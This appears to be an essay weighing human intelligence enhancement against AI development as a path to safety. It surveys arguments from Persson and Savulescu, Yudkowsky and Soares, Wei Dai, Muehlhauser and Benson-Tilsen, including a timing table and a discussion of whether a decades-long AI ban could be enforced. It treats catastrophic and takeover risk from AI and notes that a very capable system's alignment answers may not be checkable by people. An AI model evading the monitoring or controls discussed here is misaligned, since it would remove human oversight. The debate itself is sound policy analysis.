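In "The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement" (2008), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that even people with ordinary human values could make the world more dangerous by becoming more capable. They observed that it is much easier to harm people than to help them to the same degree. One person can kill many others in a minute but can rarely save as many. As science advances, more people will be able to use weapons of mass destruction, and a tiny malicious fraction of them would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Cognitive enhancement would speed up the science and increase the number of people who could misuse it.

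Suppose that *n* people are capable of causing a catastrophe, and that each has a chance *p* of doing so in any one year. The chance of at least one catastrophe in *T* years is

1 − (1 − p)^(nT)

With 1,000 capable people, each with a one in 100,000 chance a year, the chance over 50 years is 39 per cent. Universal embryo selection would roughly quadruple the number of people with IQs above 145. If the number of capable people also quadrupled, the chance would rise to 86 per cent, even if nobody became more malicious. To bring it back to 39 per cent, better vaccines, policing and safeguards would have to cut each person's chance to a quarter. Enhanced people might well invent such defences, so having more capable people wouldn't necessarily increase the overall risk.

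This conflicts with Vinge's proposal to share IA widely. Wide access weakens a sinister elite but increases the number of people who could do great harm.

Persson and Savulescu concluded that humanity urgently needs moral enhancement, perhaps through drugs or genetic changes that strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. Without it, they thought, faster cognitive enhancement would be undesirable. Elizabeth Fenton replied in 2010 that moral enhancement would itself require great scientific progress, so holding back cognitive enhancement might prevent both. Moral enhancement may also be harder than cognitive enhancement to achieve through gene editing. In the discussion of *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, a participant whose company works on gene editing said that personality depends heavily on interactions between genes, so finding the right edits would take larger samples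 than for intelligence.

The danger Persson and Savulescu described applies at least as much to machines. An enhanced child needs about 25 years to become a capable adult, and parents and teachers get to know her in that time. A malicious person could get help from a very capable AI system in an afternoon, unless its developer or the law prevented it. Augmentation looks safer in this respect, mainly because enhanced people take so long to grow up.

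### Does it matter which comes first?

If enhanced people are somewhat safer than machines but take longer to produce, it is unclear whether work on AI should wait for them. In his 2008 paper, Yudkowsky argued that enhancement had difficult safety problems of its own, and that people should seriously consider whether "friendly" AI, his term for AI with safe goals, should come first. Waiting for enhanced people could be fatal if AI turned out to be easier than enhancement, while working on friendly AI would do no harm if AI turned out to be far harder.

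Wei Dai, a programmer known for an early proposal for digital money, disputed this in 2011. Yudkowsky had compared the difficulty of AI with that of enhancement, but Wei Dai distinguished unsafe AI from safe AI. If unsafe AI is about as hard as enhancement and safe AI is much harder, an attempt to build safe AI could do harm. It would draw talented people away from enhancement, and what they learned might help somebody else build an unsafe system first.

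Another participant asked what would follow if unsafe AI were much easier than enhancement, and why researchers as clever as von Neumann would find safe AI any more achievable. Wei Dai answered that if such people couldn't attempt safe AI without unacceptable risk, he would expect them to realise this and look for a less direct way. His answer relies on their having good judgement as well as intelligence. Progress in AI since then suggests that AI is easier than enhancement.

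In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, doubted a scenario in which only a large team with IQs above 200 could build a safe AI, but people with IQs of 130 to 170 could build an unsafe one by trial and error. He thought people in the lower range could solve the safety problem in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right questions and weren't racing anybody. If they failed, he thought it would probably be for lack of rationality and philosophical skill, and he wasn't convinced that either keeps improving with IQ above about 140.

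Muehlhauser also considered giving enhancement only to people working on safe AI. This would require secrecy, which he thought would be very hard unless the method had a serious drawback, such as a 10 per cent chance of cancer, that put everyone else off. Otherwise many people would adopt it and speed up economic growth and science, including AI research. He leaned, with regret, towards thinking that a world with slower growth had a better chance, so broad enhancement might do more harm than good.

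One reader replied that Muehlhauser was asking too little of the researchers. The reader argued that a team must be likely to be right when it announces that it has built a safe AI, since there may be no second attempt. It isn't enough that ordinary clever people could eventually build one. Yudkowsky later gave much the same reason for wanting enhanced researchers.

### What changed Yudkowsky's mind

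By 2022 Yudkowsky had little hope that alignment would be solved in time. Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* a post from 1 April 2022, ostensibly a joke, announcing "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. In January 2025 Faggella interviewed Yudkowsky about enhancement as an alternative in *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*, and the reasoning appeared later that year in the book's online companion.

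Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment is solvable in principle, but that humans aren't intelligent enough to know when they have solved it. They compare today's researchers to alchemists, who were reliably fooled into thinking they were close to making gold. They think handing the problem to AI wouldn't help, because a machine capable of solving it would already be dangerous and people couldn't check its answer. Enhanced researchers might learn to notice when they were rationalising, and might eventually be right when they expected a plan to work.

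The history of alchemy counts against this too. Isaac Newton, surely among the most intelligent people who ever lived, practised alchemy for decades. His intelligence helped him where he could test his theories against precise measurements, and alignment researchers may have few of those before it is too late. People somewhat more intelligent than Newton might also have better judgement, but that is a separate assumption. Better institutions, such as teams whose only job is to find flaws in a plan, might also make researchers better calibrated.

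Yudkowsky's view has changed less than it appears. In 2008 he doubted that enhancement would arrive in time, and he still does. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, he and Soares answer no. They compare enhanced humans to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, which could never have competed with the Model T. A horse as fast as a racing car may be possible in principle, but nobody could have built one before racing cars or at around the same time.

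He now assumes that governments will halt AI development first. Enhanced researchers would then have years or decades to work on alignment without racing anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares write that enhancement can't run alongside AI development, and that it is not a plan for surviving until 2028 or 2032. They present enhancement as one of several things to try after a shutdown, and admit that it may not work.

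### The case for and against enhancement

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA), argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) that HIA would probably make a catastrophe from strong AI less likely. He has in mind gains of 30 to 50 IQ points, with access open to everyone.

Benson-Tilsen starts with the reversal test, which Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed in 2006. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce the danger. It would be a strange coincidence if today's level of intelligence happened to be the safest, so raising it would probably help. He admits that this isn't a proof, and in *HIA and X-risk part 2* he gives a counterargument. Laws and customs have adapted to people as they are, so a rapid change in either direction could disrupt them. Higher intelligence might be safer in the end even if the transition was dangerous.

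He also expects intelligent people to reduce the demand for strong AI. If millions of geniuses were already curing cancer and developing cheap energy, governments and investors would have less reason to risk building it. This might persuade the public, but companies would still want workers they could copy and run cheaply.

Benson-Tilsen agrees with Persson and Savulescu that it is easier to harm than to help, but he draws the opposite conclusion. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Good outcomes therefore need more new ideas than bad ones, so extra intelligence should do more to bring about the good ones. Both arguments can be right about different dangers. More intelligence adds little to the threat from harms that malicious people can already do, and may add a great deal to the defence against them. But enhancement could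 also enable harms that are just beyond their ability now.

Benson-Tilsen places strong AI among the problems where a first mistake could be the last, so people have to solve it by thinking rather than by trial and error. He hopes that more intelligent AI researchers would see the danger and stop, or at least find it harder to ignore warnings from people who are clearly smarter than they are. The evidence so far isn't encouraging. In 2023, the heads of several leading AI companies signed a public statement that AI poses a risk of extinction, but they continued to build it. They understood the argument, but each had competitors to keep up with.

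In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen collects reasons enhancement might make matters worse, though he doesn't believe all of them. He divides AI research into "Red" work, which scales up proven ideas in large data centres, and "Blue" work, which looks for new ideas. Enhancement would speed up Blue work more, because Blue work depends more on difficult thinking. Blue work is also harder to regulate, since people can do it with ordinary computers. Red work needs fewer new ideas, but enhanced people can gain money and status from it.

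Enhancement might help much less with restraining AI. Campaigners mostly have to explain known dangers to many people, and politicians have to negotiate. This work takes time more than brilliance, and nearly everyone they need to persuade would be unenhanced.

Alignment research may also gain less from enhancement than AI research does, because its problems often have to be solved in order. People improving an AI system can try many ideas at once and see which work, but people working on alignment may first have to understand why each earlier approach failed, and many of the problems may not show up until the dangerous system exists. Benson-Tilsen adds that alignment also requires patience and humility, which IQ tests don't measure. He compares raising only IQ to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control.

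A reader's comment on the essay gives this worry some support: millions of people already have IQs above 145, yet almost none of them work on the dangers of AI. Most of them may just disagree about the danger or have other interests, but this still suggests that more very intelligent people would not automatically mean many more alignment researchers.

Benson-Tilsen also notes that strong AI could arrive before alignment is solved even if both fields sped up equally. Suppose that at today's pace alignment needs another 60 years of work and strong AI needs another 30. For alignment to be solved first, enhanced researchers would have to speed it up more than they speed up AI research, and the table shows how many times more.

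| Enhanced researchers start work | Alignment work left | AI work left | Extra speed-up alignment needs | The same, if AI research stops until then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 60 years | 30 years | 2 times | 2 times |
| In 10 years | 50 years | 20 years | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| In 20 years | 40 years | 10 years | 4 times | 1.3 times |
| In 25 years | 35 years | 5 years | 7 times | 1.2 times |

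Each year of waiting makes the task harder unless AI research is halted while alignment research continues, in which case each year makes it easier. The case for putting enhancement first is therefore mostly a case for such a halt. If Benson-Tilsen is right that AI research would gain more from enhancement than alignment would, even a ratio of 1.2 is unattainable, and the halt would have to last even longer.

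### How long AI would have to wait

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he asked for an "extra year or two". He proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. President Trump said he would never "stifle" AI.

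Two years might be enough to improve security and testing, but not to produce enhanced researchers. A child from an embryo chosen on the first day would be about a year old at the end. On the timeline worked out earlier, researchers from iterated embryo selection would start work around 2067, so a halt that began in 2027 would have to last 40 years before they could contribute. They would then need years or decades to work on alignment. One commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* guessed that $200 million to $1 billion could make strong enhancement technically possible within five to ten years. Even then, the children would not start doing research until the late 2050s or early 2060s.

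AI assistance is the only augmentation likely to improve much in two years, and a halt would restrict the systems it depends on. Yudkowsky and Soares would allow carefully targeted AI for biotechnology, which might shorten the laboratory work but not the time enhanced children need to grow up.

They also want a different kind of halt from Amodei's. *Resources for Chapter 13*, another part of the book's online companion, calls for a global ban on advanced AI development "for a long period of time". Elsewhere in the companion, Yudkowsky and Soares write that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division can't be allowed to exist. A slowdown agreed among leading companies would not be enough, because anyone outside the agreement could catch up within 40 years.

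Inspectors could find large data centres by their demand for power and chips, but that would not be enough to enforce a ban on dangerous AI for several decades. Suppose research continued quietly and halved the computing power needed for a dangerous system every four years. A system that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 100 after 40 years, few enough to hide in an ordinary building. The ban would have to cover research on algorithms as well, or become steadily more intrusive. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a monitoring regime can't last forever, which is why they want another way out.

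A long halt would also bring risks. In the discussion of *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, a commenter feared that a dictatorship with modern surveillance might never fall, and that such rule could spread to more and more of the world over several generations. Another participant answered that the world has become more democratic over time. But a ban strict enough to stop private research would need a lot of surveillance, and whoever ran it would be hard to remove.

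Benson-Tilsen makes a more modest case in *New cause area*. He still gives a pause top priority, but thinks work on enhancement is worthwhile even if nobody can guarantee a pause. He estimates that having a way out in 40 years instead of 50 might reduce existential risk by about one percentage point. A simple model makes this plausible. If the chance that strong AI still hasn't arrived halves every 15 years, there is about a 6 per cent chance that it arrives between 40 and 50 years from now. Enhanced people who could prevent a catastrophe in one of every six such cases would lower the risk by one point.

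The estimate depends heavily on the forecast. If the chance halves every five years instead, only about 0.3 per cent of the probability falls in that decade, and the benefit shrinks to a twentieth of a percentage point. Someone who expects strong AI that soon has little reason to spend money on enhancement before there is a halt.
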